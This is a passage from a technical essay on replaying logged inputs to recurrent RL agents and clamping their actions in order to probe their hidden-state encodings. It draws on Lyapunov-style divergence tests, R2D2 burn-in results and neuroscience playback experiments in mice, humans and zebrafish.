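d_t = ‖h'_t − h_t‖

With any internal noise switched off, only the starting states can make the copies differ.

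She chooses the two starting states to suit the question. To check the effect of a blank start, she gives one copy the hidden state saved during the live run and the other copy zeros. The copy with the saved state reproduces the on-policy recording, as in self-replay, so d_t is the error caused by blanking the state. To check whether tiny errors such as rounding grow, she starts one copy from the saved state and the other from the same state plus a little random noise. To check whether the agent can hold a cue under these inputs, she starts one copy from a state saved in an Up episode and the other from a state saved at the same step of a Down episode.

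The finite-time Lyapunov indicator summarises the curve as the average growth rate of the logarithm of the distance. Over K steps it is

λ = (1/K) Σ log(d_(t+k+1) / d_(t+k)) = (1/K) log(d_(t+K) / d_t)

where k runs from 0 to K − 1. A negative value means that the difference fades, zero means that it persists, and a positive value means that it grows. If λ = −0.05, each step multiplies the distance by e^(−0.05) = 0.951, so the difference shrinks tenfold in ln(10)/0.05 = 46 steps.

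The intermediate distances cancel in the sum, so the indicator depends only on the first and last distances, and the researcher should also plot the whole curve. Suppose the states have a length of about 1 and the copies start 0.001 apart. In 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits, a difference that fades at −0.05 per step reaches the rounding limit after about 180 steps. If it then stays there until step 1,000, the indicator for the full run is −0.009, which makes the fading look about five times slower than it was. Growth is also limited, because many hidden units can only take values between −1 and 1. A growing difference eventually levels off, and a long window then pulls the indicator towards zero.

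As with shifts between whole distributions, the total distance d_t can hide the part that a probe reads. Suppose the saved and blank states differ by 10 in directions unrelated to the cue and by 0.3 in the direction a cue probe reads. If the first difference fades and the second persists, d_t falls by 97%, but the blank copy never recovers the cue. The researcher should therefore also plot w·(h'_t − h_t), the difference between the two copies' probe scores.

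### Stable in the live environment but not under replay

An agent that recovers quickly from errors while acting may not recover from them under replay. The reason is easy to derive when the agent and its environment are both linear.

Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, studied recurrent networks that learn to push a mass to a target while observing its position but not its velocity. In the linear version, the environment's state x, the observation y, the hidden state h and the push u follow

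x_(t+1) = A x_t + B u_t

y_t = C x_t

h_(t+1) = W h_t + m y_(t+1)

u_t = z·h_t

W contains the recurrent weights, m the input weights and z the output weights. Ger and Barak stack x and h into one vector and update it at every step with a joint matrix P. The top row of blocks in P is A and Bzᵀ, and the bottom row is mCA and W. P also determines how a small initial difference between two live runs changes at each step.

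Under replay, both copies receive the same stored observations, so the term with y cancels when we subtract one from the other:

h'_(t+1) − h_(t+1) = W (h'_t − h_t)

Errors in the closed loop therefore follow P, while errors under replay follow W alone.

The two can behave very differently. In an invented example, the hidden state and the environment's state, here called s, are one number each:

h_(t+1) = h_t − 0.5 s_t

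s_(t+1) = 0.5 h_t + 0.5 s_t

The joint matrix has rows (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.5). Its eigenvalues are 0.75 ± 0.433i, with magnitude √0.75 = 0.866. In the live run, errors pass back and forth between the memory and the environment, but over time they shrink, on average being multiplied by 0.866 per step. Under replay, the recurrent weight is 1, so an error in the hidden state never changes.

| Step | Live error in h | Live error in s | Replay error in h |
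|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 6 | −0.42 | 0 | 1 |
| 12 | 0.18 | 0 | 1 |
| 24 | 0.03 | 0 | 1 |

The live error fades because later observations correct the memory, which stored observations can't do. With a recurrent weight of 1.1, the live loop would still be stable, multiplying errors by 0.894 at each step, but a replay error would grow almost tenfold in 24 steps.

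A hidden-state difference can also grow in the live loop but disappear under replay. Early in training, Ger and Barak's networks pushed against the mass's current position and had no estimate of its velocity. The recurrent weights W had barely changed by then, so the analysis sets them to zero. The eigenvalues of P are then 1 ± √σ, where σ is the overlap between the input and output weights, and training made σ slightly negative. If σ were −0.04, live errors would grow by about 2% per step, or 2.7-fold over a 50-step episode. Under replay, the same network would lose any hidden-state difference after one step, because with W = 0 the hidden state depends only on the latest observation. The live loop became stable only later in training, when the network had learned to infer velocity.

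Ger and Barak also compared two nonlinear networks. One learned in the live task, and the other learned to imitate a trained teacher's outputs on fixed white-noise inputs. Partway through training, the imitator's performance in the live task broke down. It later recovered, while the imitator's error on the fixed inputs improved only slightly. The experiment studied learning rather than recording, but it shows how little one can learn about a network's stability in the loop from its responses to fixed inputs.

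For a nonlinear agent, the derivative of the update f with respect to the hidden state takes the place of the matrix W. Because this derivative changes from step to step, the researcher can't tell from a single matrix whether the difference will fade, persist or grow. She has to run the two-copy test on the inputs she plans to replay.

### What the measurements in trained agents cover

Li and colleagues, who found the "ghost orbits", measured the Lyapunov indicator in trained agents that navigated mazes or played video games from the Procgen collection. Each agent attempted the same level repeatedly and kept its hidden state between attempts. Once it had found a good route, its hidden states settled into a repeating loop. This happened with plain recurrent networks, gated recurrent units and Mamba, a more recent recurrent design.

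Over 1,000 steps, the trained agents' indicators clustered below zero, while those of networks with random weights were positive. The published distributions cover gated recurrent units in the mazes and the game Jumper, and Mamba in Jumper. They don't include plain recurrent networks, which appear among the loops.

These indicators describe the coupled system of agent and environment, not replay. Li and colleagues ran pairs of simulations that differed by a tiny disturbance and measured how far apart their combined environment and hidden states moved. Each agent kept acting, so its observations could correct its memory. The environment also returned to the same starting position after every attempt, which would have removed differences in position whatever the network did. In the linear example, such a test would measure the factor of 0.866 rather than the recurrent weight of 1.

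In another experiment, Li and colleagues added random noise to the hidden state alone at a single step. In the mazes and most of the games, the hidden state soon returned to its loop. In Bossfight and Bigfish it often took much longer, which they attribute to enemies and other moving objects that the agent doesn't fully control. Although only the hidden state was disturbed, this would be a replay test only if later observations couldn't change in response. The description leaves some doubt about this because it says the observation stream was "otherwise unchanged", but Li and colleagues discuss the results as properties of the closed loop.

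One of their calculations comes closer to replay. At 50 points along one maze agent's loop, they examined how the network alone would respond to a small change in its hidden state, and found that it pulled the state back whichever direction the change took. But the calculation leaves out the inputs and treats time as continuous. A recurrent eigenvalue of −1.5, for example, gives a rate of −1.5 − 1 = −2.5 in continuous time, which looks strongly stable, but in a network that updates in steps it makes the change flip sign and grow by half at each step.

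The ghost-orbit experiment is a true replay test, with 100,000 copies instead of two. After 1,000 steps, Li and colleagues kept the copies whose hidden states repeated. Over one full cycle, these states returned to within about 0.00001 of their earlier values, so the copies had settled. They had settled into many different loops, however, so the starting state still affected the hidden state after 1,000 steps of identical inputs.

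These starting states were random, and many may have been unlike any state the agent reaches in practice. Still, the experiment is direct evidence that a trained agent can settle into the wrong state under replay.

### Two stable responses to the same inputs

Small differences can fade while large ones persist. Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues (2020) give the theory for this in *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks*. A network has the echo state property for a given input sequence if it eventually follows the same path from every starting state. Their echo index counts the stable paths that a network can follow under one input sequence. Their example is a network that adds numbers modulo N, which has to respond to the same inputs in N different ways, depending on its starting number.

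An agent in the T-Maze needs something similar, because it has to respond to an identical corridor in two ways. Take an invented memory unit with the update

h_t = tanh(2h_(t-1) + x_t)

where x_t is 0 in the corridor. The unit has two stable values, 0.96 after an Up cue and −0.96 after a Down cue. If we add a small error to either value, the error shrinks about sixfold per step, which gives an indicator of −1.8. But if we start one copy at 0.96 and the other at −0.96, the distance between them stays the same, and the indicator is 0. The unit corrects small errors and keeps the cue, so a researcher who tested only small errors could wrongly conclude that the starting state doesn't matter.

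A blank start at 0 lies between the two stable values, and the unit stays there if the input is exactly 0. But if the corridor supplies a constant input of 0.01, the unit moves to about 0.96 within ten steps in both Up and Down mazes. The replayed state then looks like a normal memory of an Up cue. Measuring its distance from typical on-policy states would not reveal the problem, and a probe trained on-policy would predict "Up" with high confidence in every episode.

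Ceni and colleagues show that a network with fixed weights can have one stable response to some inputs and two to others, and they prove that sufficiently large inputs leave only one. In the example, a single input of 2 moves the values 0.96 and −0.96 to about 1.00 and 0.08. Both are positive, so both copies settle at 0.96 when the corridor resumes, and the Down cue is lost. A replayed log with unusual observations could erase a memory in the same way, even if the replay began from the correct state. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises the same concern about agents that never reset their memory, since a novel observation could do lasting damage to a hidden state that accumulates the whole history.

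The researcher should therefore run the two-copy test on the actual logs, with differences as large as those the recording method creates. A result from one maze or one player's log may not hold for another.

### Blank, stored and burned-in starts

People who train recurrent agents on stored experience ran into the starting-state problem long before anyone used replay to diagnose a missing encoding. The best-known study is the 2019 paper on R2D2, an agent that learned Atari games from fragments of its past play. Kapturowski et al. compared starting each fragment from a blank hidden state with starting it from the state stored during the original play. They also tried both with burn-in, in which the network processes some initial steps only to let its hidden state settle.

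They measured the effect on the network's Q-values, its estimates of the future reward from each action:

ΔQ = ‖q(ĥ) − q(h)‖ / |max q(ĥ)|

Here ĥ is the hidden state the network reaches by processing the fragment, h is the state stored at the same step during the original play, and q gives the Q-values for a hidden state. Dividing by the largest Q-value puts the discrepancies on a common scale.

Blank starts gave much larger discrepancies than stored states at the first step used for training. By the last step the gap had narrowed, but blank starts were still clearly worse. Adding burn-in to a blank start reduced the discrepancy at the first step but made little difference at the last. Stored states with burn-in gave the smallest discrepancy at the last step.

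This pattern would make sense if part of the error fades and part persists. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (Clark, Evers and Hare, 2025) lists R2D2's standard settings as a burn-in of 40 steps followed by 80 steps of training. If the difference faded at an exponential rate of −0.05 per step, 13.5% of it would remain after the burn-in and only 0.25% by the end of the fragment. Burn-in would then matter mostly at the beginning of training on the fragment. An error that doesn't fade would remain at the end with or without burn-in.

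ΔQ also includes a problem that a recording study can avoid. The agent's weights keep changing in training, so a stored state comes from an older version of the network. Let h* be the state that the current weights would reach if they processed the whole history from its first step. Then

ĥ − h = (ĥ − h*) + (h* − h)

The difference ĥ − h* comes from the wrong starting state, and h* − h comes from the change in weights. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026), which trains agents with a compact memory, avoids stale states by rebuilding the agent's state from its history under the current weights. In a recording study, the weights are frozen, so if the researcher loads the right checkpoint, h* equals h and a stored state is an exact starting point.

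Stale states don't always harm training. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* reports that refreshing the stored states with gradients made little difference compared with leaving them stale. This doesn't show that stale states are safe for decoding, because an agent may learn well enough from slightly wrong hidden states even if a probe couldn't read a particular cue from them.

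Training cuts histories short mainly to save computation. Clark and colleagues calculate that R2D2's settings require 15,360 passes through the image-processing layers for each batch of training data. They also note that a short burn-in produces atypical hidden states, and that the first step after it has only the burn-in as context. A researcher recording a finished agent needs to process each episode only once, so she can usually start from the first step if the log goes back that far.

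### What burn-in can recover

Burn-in can restore information that recent inputs determine. Ger and Barak's agent, for example, can infer the mass's velocity from its recent positions, so a few replayed steps should be enough if the error from the blank start fades quickly. In a maze with visible landmarks, burn-in may also restore the encoding of an agent's location once the agent has passed one or two of them.

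Burn-in can't restore a cue that appeared before the fragment and left no trace in it, as in the mid-corridor T-Maze fragment. More generally, after n steps from a fixed blank state, the hidden state can't contain more information about a cue c than the n inputs do:

I(c; ĥ_n) ≤ I(c; x_1, …, x_n)

where I is mutual information. This bound is a derivation, and it holds for every network and every length of burn-in.

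The two-copy test shows what a longer burn-in could achieve. Suppose one copy starts from the saved state, the other starts blank, and both receive the agent's own recorded inputs. If their hidden states converge completely, the on-policy state by then contains only what the fragment's inputs determine. The old cue is gone from the live run too, so the researcher can't attribute its absence at that point to the blank start. If the copies stay apart in the direction that the cue probe reads, the on-policy state still contains the cue, and a longer burn-in won't recover it in the blank copy. The researcher then needs a log that starts before the cue, or a saved hidden state.

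For a variable that recent inputs do determine, she can use the same curves to choose the burn-in length. Suppose the blank start changes the probe's score by 2 at first, and nearly all the on-policy scores are more than 0.1 from the threshold. If the difference decays exponentially at a rate of 0.05 per step, it takes ln(2/0.1)/0.05 = 60 steps to fall below 0.1. After a burn-in of only 40 steps, the difference would still be 0.27, which is enough to change some of the answers.

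If nobody saved the hidden states, she can start several copies from different states, such as zeros, random values and states from other episodes. If their states still differ after the burn-in, at least some of them must be wrong. Matching states are weaker evidence, because all the copies can settle on the same wrong value. In the tanh example with an input of 0, copies that start at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 all settle at 0.96, even if the agent was in a Down maze and its true hidden state was −0.96.

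## What happens when an animal's own sensory input is played back to it?

To compare neural activity during live and replayed input, neuroscientists let an animal's movements control what it sees in virtual reality, then play the same images back while its movements have no effect on them. Some neurons respond as they did before, but others respond less or differently. The results are harder to interpret than they would be for an artificial agent, because researchers can't reset an animal's brain or repeat the noise inside it.

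### Mice in a repeating corridor

In *Spatial modulation of visual responses arises in cortex with active navigation*, Diamanti, Reddy and colleagues (2021) had mice with their heads held still run on a treadmill to move along a virtual corridor. The corridor contained a grating and a plaid pattern, then the same two patterns again 40 cm further on. A neuron that responds only to what the mouse sees should be equally active in both places. If it is more active in one of them, its activity also carries information about the mouse's position.

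The researchers measured this difference with a spatial modulation index:

SMI = (R_p − R_n) / (R_p + R_n)

R_p is the neuron's response at its preferred position, and R_n is its response at the identical-looking position 40 cm away. The index is 0 if the responses are equal, 0.5 if one is three times the other, and 1 if the neuron responds in only one segment. Diamanti and colleagues found each neuron's preferred position from odd-numbered trials and calculated the index from even-numbered ones. If they had used the same trials for both, noise alone would have made one response look larger and pushed the index above zero.

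While the mice controlled the scene, the median index was 0.39 in the primary visual cortex but only 0.07 in the nerve endings that bring visual signals there from the thalamus, so the position signal seems to arise in the cortex. It also depends on experience. In two mice, the median in the primary visual cortex rose from 0.24 on the first day in the corridor to 0.45 on the fifth.

The mice then watched a recording of an earlier session. They could still run, but running no longer moved the scene.

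| Area | Mouse during playback | Median SMI, live | Median SMI, playback | Sessions | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary visual cortex | Running | 0.42 | 0.38 | 32 | 0.01 |
| Primary visual cortex | Still | 0.38 | 0.18 | 24 | 0.005 |
| Higher visual areas | Running | 0.40 | 0.27 | 41 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Higher visual areas | Still | 0.34 | 0.11 | 33 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Inputs from the thalamus | Running | 0.08 | 0.05 | 18 | 0.29 |
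| Inputs from the thalamus | Still | 0.07 | 0.03 | 18 | 0.053 |

The live values differ between rows because each row includes only sessions with at least ten usable playback trials of that kind.

Visual neurons are less active when a mouse is still, but that alone wouldn't lower the index, which stays the same if both responses halve. Extra background activity would lower it, since adding the same amount to both responses increases only the denominator. But average activity in the cortex didn't change significantly when the mice ran during playback, so extra background activity is unlikely to explain the fall in those sessions.

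A lower index doesn't necessarily mean the position signal got weaker, though. The researchers kept the preferred positions from the live trials, so a neuron that switched its preference to the other segment would get a negative index, no matter how strong its new preference was. This is like testing an on-policy probe on a replayed recording without training a new one.

The index also measures single neurons, while a probe can combine many. Suppose each of 900 neurons separates the two segments by only 0.1 standard deviations, and their noise is independent. Together they separate the segments by 0.1 × √900 = 3 standard deviations, enough for a probe to be right 93% of the time. Real neurons share some of their noise, so they would do worse, but a probe might still decode the segment accurately from neurons with a median index of 0.11.

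### Separating missing feedback from standing still

A mouse that stands still during playback has both lost control of the scene and stopped running. Running itself changes how mouse visual neurons respond, so either change could explain the fall from 0.38 to 0.18. If the mouse runs during playback, its behavioural state is closer to that of the live session, and the main difference is the feedback. The fall from 0.42 to 0.38 is therefore the better estimate of the effect of feedback in primary visual cortex. In higher visual areas, the equivalent fall was about a third.

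The separation isn't perfect. Diamanti and colleagues counted speeds above 1 cm/s as running and speeds below 5 cm/s as still, so slow walking could count as both. A running mouse's speed also differs from the video's, so signals from its legs conflict with what it sees, which may partly explain the fall.

Some neurons in a mouse's visual cortex respond when the scene suddenly stops although the mouse keeps running. Researchers had identified these "mismatch" neurons by comparing live running with playback to a stationary mouse. In *Redefining sensorimotor mismatch selectivity in the visual cortex*, Muzzu and Saleem (2023) argue that the choice of comparison can matter a great deal, and that live running should instead be compared with playback to a running mouse.

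Their best evidence comes from mice that other researchers had raised in the dark. Some had only ever seen a virtual scene that moved with their running. Their neurons responded more strongly when the live scene halted than when the same halts were played back while they ran, so control of the scene made a difference. Other mice had only ever seen a scene that moved independently of them. Their neurons responded about equally to live halts and to halts played back while they ran, but less to halts played back while they were stationary. A researcher who had compared live halts only with stationary playback would have concluded that these mice detected mismatches too.

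In an earlier experiment, Muzzu and Saleem (2021, *Feature selectivity can explain mismatch signals in mouse visual cortex*) showed mice gratings that drifted at a constant speed whatever the mice did. In a random quarter of trials, the grating stopped for one second. Of 1,019 neurons, 615 responded reliably to the stop, and the responses were larger when the mice were running. By an older criterion, 13% of the neurons would have counted as mismatch neurons, although the mice's running had never controlled the gratings. Many of the neurons that became more active simply preferred stationary or slow patterns.

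### People walking and people watching

Solyga, Zelechowski and Keller (2026), in *Visuomotor mismatch EEG responses over occipital cortex of freely moving human subjects*, ran a similar comparison in people. Participants walked around an oval virtual corridor wearing a virtual-reality headset and a cap with eight electrodes that recorded electrical activity from the scalp (EEG). Every 10 to 15 seconds, the scene halted for half a second while they kept walking. These halts produced a strong response over the visual cortex that peaked after about 180 milliseconds. The response to the halts was much smaller when participants sat and watched a playback of their own walk.

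The two sets of participants overlapped only partly. Solyga and colleagues excluded some walking sessions because of noise, and about 23% of participants stopped the playback early because they felt sick. The researchers had removed the head's pitch and roll from the video to reduce nausea. A few volunteers watched a version that kept these movements, and their response was still smaller than during walking. The response was also smaller in a separate group who watched someone else's playback before they walked, so the order of the sessions doesn't explain the difference.

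But the playback viewers were sitting down, so this comparison has the same weakness as stationary playback in mice. Solyga and colleagues offer some evidence that walking doesn't amplify every visual response. When each halt ended, the scene jumped to the participant's current position, and seated viewers responded to this jump about as strongly as walkers did. Walking could still amplify responses to halts in particular, and ruling that out would require a playback to people who are walking.

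The experiment also differs from a loss of encoding because a seated viewer's smaller response to a halt in the video may be correct. The halt is a mismatch only for someone who is moving.

### Zebrafish that swim without moving

Ahrens, Huang and colleagues (2013), in *Two-photon calcium imaging during fictive navigation in virtual environments*, removed all feedback from the body by paralysing zebrafish larvae. They recorded from the motor nerves in the tail to work out where each fish was trying to swim, and moved the scene beneath it to match. Each fish navigated among light and dark areas for five minutes, then saw the same images again without being able to control them.

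One neuron in the forebrain had the same activity both times. Two others in the same fish also followed the images, but the strength of their responses changed during playback. In other experiments with moving gratings, the activity of neurons related to swimming changed much more, because the fish swam differently, often more vigorously, when they had no control. These are individual examples, so they don't show how common each kind of neuron is.

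The swimming neurons may not have lost any information. Their activity still followed the fish's swimming, but the swimming no longer matched the original run. Researchers probing for an animal's movements should therefore use its movements during playback as labels. Likewise, to decode a replayed agent's next action, they should use the action it would now choose, which may differ from the logged one.

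### Why the same input can produce different activity

Buckley and Toyoizumi (2018), in *A theory of how active behavior stabilises neural activity*, use a simple model to explain why playback can change brain activity even when the sensory input is exactly the same. A single number, B, stands for the activity of a population of neurons. Without feedback or outside input, it follows

dB_o/dt = −B_o/τ + ξ_o

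The first term pulls the activity back towards zero, more slowly when τ is larger. The second is random noise from inside the brain. The noise adds variance at a constant rate σ², while the pull removes it at a rate of 2V_o/τ, where V_o is the variance of B_o. The two balance when

V_o = σ²τ/2

In the closed loop, activity produces movement, and movement changes the sensory input. The model treats this feedback as instant, with a strength w:

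dB_c/dt = −B_c/τ + wB_c + ξ_c = −((1 − wτ)/τ) B_c + ξ_c

This is the first equation again with τ/(1 − wτ) in place of τ, so

V_c = V_o / (1 − wτ)

If w is negative, the feedback opposes any change in activity and the variance falls.

For playback, Buckley and Toyoizumi feed the recorded input, wB_c, to an identical brain with new noise:

dB_r/dt = −B_r/τ + wB_c + ξ_r

Because the equation is linear, we can split B_r into a response to the new noise and a response S to the recorded input. The new noise follows the first equation, so it contributes a variance of V_o. To find the variance of S, we first need its covariance C with the original activity. C stops changing when

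((2 − wτ)/τ) C = wV_c, which gives C = wτV_c / (2 − wτ)

The variance of S stops changing when 2V_S/τ = 2wC, so V_S = wτC. The new noise is independent of the recorded input, so the variances add:

V_r = V_o + (wτ)²V_c / (2 − wτ)

In their example, τ = 1.05 and w = −0.5, so wτ = −0.525. The closed-loop variance is then V_o/1.525, or about 0.66 V_o, where V_o is the open-loop variance. Under playback, the variance is about 1.07 V_o. The brain receives the same input in both cases, but the variance of its activity is about 63% higher under playback.

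In the live loop, a random rise in activity produces input that pushes the activity back down. Under playback, that push still arrives when activity rose in the original run, regardless of what the new noise is doing. The recorded input therefore adds to the fluctuations instead of correcting them. It also gives the playback activity a slight negative correlation with the original, about −0.16.

Playback can make an encoding harder to read. Suppose an outside cue adds a constant input I, which the playback also reproduces. Average activity is then τI/(1 − wτ) in both the live loop and playback, so the average difference between two cues doesn't change. But the standard deviation of the noise is about 28% larger under playback. If the cues are 3 standard deviations apart in the live loop, they are 2.35 apart under playback, and the accuracy of the best probe that reads B at one moment falls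 from 93% to 88%. These accuracies are derived from the model, not measured.

Buckley and Toyoizumi tested the prediction about variance on existing recordings of 1,908 cells in 32 zebrafish. The fish spent three minutes swimming against a simulated current (the closed loop), then three minutes in playback. On average, slow fluctuations were smaller in the closed loop (p = 0.046), and neurons were less correlated with one another (p = 0.005). The first result is only just significant, and tiredness or adaptation could have contributed to both, since playback always came second. A more convincing result came from estimating how strongly feedback acted on each neuron and using this to predict how much its fluctuations would change. The predictions had a correlation of 0.39 with the actual changes, which a general drift over time wouldn't easily explain.

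### What carries over to artificial agents

The extra variance depends on the noise being different each time. Subtracting the closed-loop equation from the playback equation removes the recorded input:

d(B_r − B_c)/dt = −(B_r − B_c)/τ + (ξ_r − ξ_c)

The last term vanishes if the noise is the same in both runs or absent. A noiseless agent that receives its full history from the correct starting state therefore wouldn't show the effect. With new noise, the difference has a variance of 2V_o, about three times that of the live activity.

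The effect needs noise inside the network, such as active dropout or random hidden variables that the agent draws at each step. Random action choices don't count if the replay feeds in the stored actions. If an agent has internal noise, the researcher can replay the same log once with the saved noise and many times with new noise. If a probe works with the saved noise but does worse with new noise, the change in noise is responsible. Whether new noise raises or lowers the variance depends on the feedback loop. In the model, positive feedback makes live activity more variable than playback.

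Playback to an animal also repeats less of the original experience than a full replay does for an agent.

| Recording | Images | Movement signals | Internal noise | Starting state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse running during playback | Same | New, and in conflict with the images | New | Different |
| Person sitting during playback | Nearly the same | Those of a seated person | New | Different |
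| Paralysed zebrafish during playback | Same | New commands, no feedback from the body | New | Different |
| Agent replaying its full history | Same | Same | None, or the same if saved | Same |
| Agent replaying observations only | Same | Missing or new | Depends on the agent | Same if saved |

The mouse experiment most resembles the last row, where the agent's newly chosen actions replace the stored ones. So its numbers can't be used to predict how much an agent would lose under a full replay. They are more relevant to logs that lack actions, where a feature that depends on both movement and vision could be lost.

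In an invented example, one unit in an agent subtracts the movement the agent attempted from the movement it saw. The unit's value is 1 − 1 = 0 when the agent moves normally, 0 − 0 = 0 when it stands still, and 0 − 1 = −1 when something blocks it. A replay that sets every past action to zero changes these values to 1, 0 and 0. A new probe on this unit could still detect whether the scene moved, but it couldn't distinguish a blocked agent from one that chose to stand still. Feeding in the stored actions would restore the difference. If the agent instead supplied its own new actions, the unit's value would be −1 whenever the agent tried to move while the recorded scene stood still, even if nothing had blocked it in the original run.

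## Can the agent's actions be fixed while the environment keeps responding?

When an agent is shown a replay of a human player's log, it no longer controls what happens, and its observations come from a file instead of a live environment. An action clamp removes only the agent's control. The researcher overrides the agent's choices with a prescribed sequence of actions, and the environment computes the consequences as it runs.

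### One step of a clamped run

1. The environment produces the observation o_t.
2. The agent updates its hidden state, h_t = f(h_(t-1), o_t, c_(t-1)), where c_(t-1) is the action the environment executed at the previous step.
3. The agent proposes an action a_t. The researcher records h_t and a_t.
4. The environment executes the prescribed action c_t instead of a_t, and moves to a new state.

Under replay, the environment doesn't respond to the agent's action, because the next observation comes from the log. Suppose the prescribed action is to walk through a door in a maze that opens and shuts at random, and the door is shut. A clamped agent observes a shut door, but a replayed agent observes the next room if the door was open during the original run.

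The table lists the links that each kind of recording preserves.

| Recording | Observations follow from executed actions | Executed actions follow from the hidden state | Memory carries forward | Reported action matches the executed one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Action clamp | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Action clamp that reports the intended action | Yes | No | Yes | Only when the two coincide |
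| Replay of a human player's full log | Only in the original run | No | Yes | Yes, as logged |
| Replay of the same log without its actions | Only in the original run | No | Yes | No |
| Replay of a fragment from a blank state | Only in the original run | No | Not from before the fragment | Yes, as logged |

The ordinary clamp therefore cuts exactly one link, the one from the hidden state to the executed action.

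### When a clamp and a replay give the same recording

In an environment without randomness, a clamp may add nothing to a full replay. Suppose the researcher starts the environment in the human player's starting state and clamps the agent to the human's actions. The first observation and the first executed action are then the same as in the log, so the second observation is too, and so on to the end. Because the agent receives the logged inputs, its hidden states match those of a full replay, by the induction argument for self-replay. If they don't match, the log or the replay software has left something out. If they match and a probe fails on both runs, playing observations from a file did not cause the failure.

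The two recordings differ if the environment makes new random choices or if the researcher changes the environment on purpose. A deliberate change is often more useful, because she can run the same prescribed actions in Up mazes and Down mazes, so that the actions carry no information about the cue. In the T-Maze, she could get the same result by editing one observation in a log, but in a richer environment, where the cue affects many later observations, she needs the environment to compute them.

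Cutting the link from hidden state to action can also remove an encoding. In an invented example, an agent walks down a corridor three lanes wide and can see which lane it is in. It moves to the top lane after an Up cue and the bottom lane after a Down cue, but its network has no memory of the cue. A probe can read the cue from the hidden state at every step in the corridor, because the current observation reveals it. The probe also succeeds on self-replay, since the stored observations show the lane. But if the researcher clamps the agent to walk straight down the middle lane, accuracy falls to 50%, because the agent was storing the cue in its position. An encoding that survives this clamp must be in the network's memory. Neither on-policy recording nor self-replay could show whether this agent's encoding was in memory.

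### Reporting the executed action or the intended one

If the agent receives its last action as an input, the researcher has to decide whether to report the intended or the executed action during a clamp. Take an agent that tracks its position in a featureless corridor by adding up its reported moves. It tries to go right at all 50 steps, but the prescribed sequence contains 30 moves to the right and 20 to the left, in an order that never runs into a wall. The agent ends up 10 cells to the right of where it started. If the researcher reports the executed actions, the agent's estimate is 10 cells. If she reports the intended ones, the estimate is 50, and no observation corrects it. Reporting the intended actions would therefore make a position probe fail even though the agent can track its position.

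Reporting the executed action is therefore the better default. Reporting the intended action creates a different experiment, which tests whether the agent can infer from its observations that its actions aren't having their usual effect.

Even a correctly reported action can mislead some agents. *Shaking the foundations* (2021), which analyses sequence models that choose actions, explains that a model can develop false beliefs, or "delusions", if it treats its own actions as evidence about something hidden. For example, a researcher trains an agent to imitate a human teacher who saw the cue clearly, while the agent gets only a blurred view. The teacher stepped upwards 90% of the time in Up mazes and 10% of the time in Down mazes, so the agent learns that an upward step is a sign of an Up maze. In a Down maze, the blurred view leaves it with a 20% belief in Up. The researcher then forces it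 to step upwards, and its belief becomes

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69%

The forced step contained no information about the maze, but a probe would now probably decode the wrong cue. *Shaking the foundations* argues that a model should treat each action it has generated as an intervention. The problem arises only if a hidden factor affects both the actions and the observations in the training data, and even then it may be negligible if the observations are informative enough. To check for it, the researcher can force the same action in both mazes and see whether the decoded cue follows the action or the maze.

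### Clamping only a few steps

A full clamp prescribes every action, while a partial clamp overrides the agent at a few chosen steps and otherwise leaves it in control. (The random exploratory actions in the experiment by Lambrechts and colleagues amount to partial forcing at random steps.)

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* also reports a partial clamp. The researchers made their box-pushing agent stand still for up to five steps at the start of a level, then let it act freely. With these pauses, the agent solved more of the levels that were harder than its training levels. The researchers take this as evidence of planning, because a planning agent could use the extra time to refine its plan.

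*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a similar effect in the same family of agents. Feeding the network the first observation ten times raised the solve rate by 4.7%. Repeating an observation pauses the environment, while forcing the agent to stand still lets the environment keep running. Both methods show the agent the same picture in Sokoban, a puzzle where nothing moves unless the player does, but the pictures would differ in a game with moving enemies.

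These experiments measured solved levels, not probe accuracy, but they suggest that a clamp could strengthen an encoding of the agent's plan by giving the network more time to compute it. A researcher who compares plan probes across conditions should therefore match the number of network updates as well as the position in the level. A short pause is also fairly natural for these agents. Earlier work cited in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* found that they often pause for a few steps on their own, and that their plans change faster when they do.

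### How foreign is the prescribed sequence?

If the agent assigns probabilities to its actions, the researcher can calculate how likely it was to choose the prescribed sequence itself:

log P = Σ log π(c_t | h_t)

Here π(c_t | h_t) is the probability the agent assigns to the prescribed action c_t at step t, given its hidden state h_t in the clamped run.

The joint probability of a sequence of actions shrinks quickly as the sequence gets longer. Fifty actions with a probability of 0.8 each have a joint probability of 0.8⁵⁰, or about 0.000014. But a low joint probability alone doesn't show that the sequence is foreign to the agent, because any particular long sequence is improbable if the agent acts at random.

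If an agent moves right with probability 0.8 and left with probability 0.2 at every step, the log-probability of its 50-step runs averages −25.0, with a standard deviation of 3.9. A sequence of 50 moves to the right has a log-probability of −11.2, so it is far more probable than a typical run. It is still atypical, because the agent's runs contain ten moves to the left on average, and only 0.0014% contain none. A sequence of 50 moves to the left has a log-probability of −80.5, about 14 standard deviations below the average.

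The researcher should therefore compare the prescribed sequence's score with the scores of the agent's own runs, and treat a score far from their average in either direction as a warning. She should also plot the probability of each prescribed action, since the sum can look normal even when it includes an action that the agent would almost never take. If the agent always takes the action with the highest estimated value, any other action has a probability of zero. She can instead count the prescribed actions that differ from the agent's choice and measure how far each one's estimated value falls below the highest.

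### Why reweighting fails for long clamps

Importance weighting might recover on-policy statistics from clamped runs. The researcher weights each run by the agent's probability of choosing its actions divided by her own probability of prescribing them, so runs that the agent would often produce count for more.

Fixing the agent's actions to a single sequence of 50 moves to the right can't work. Those runs cover 0.0014% of what the agent does, and reweighting them can't recover the hidden states it reaches in the rest.

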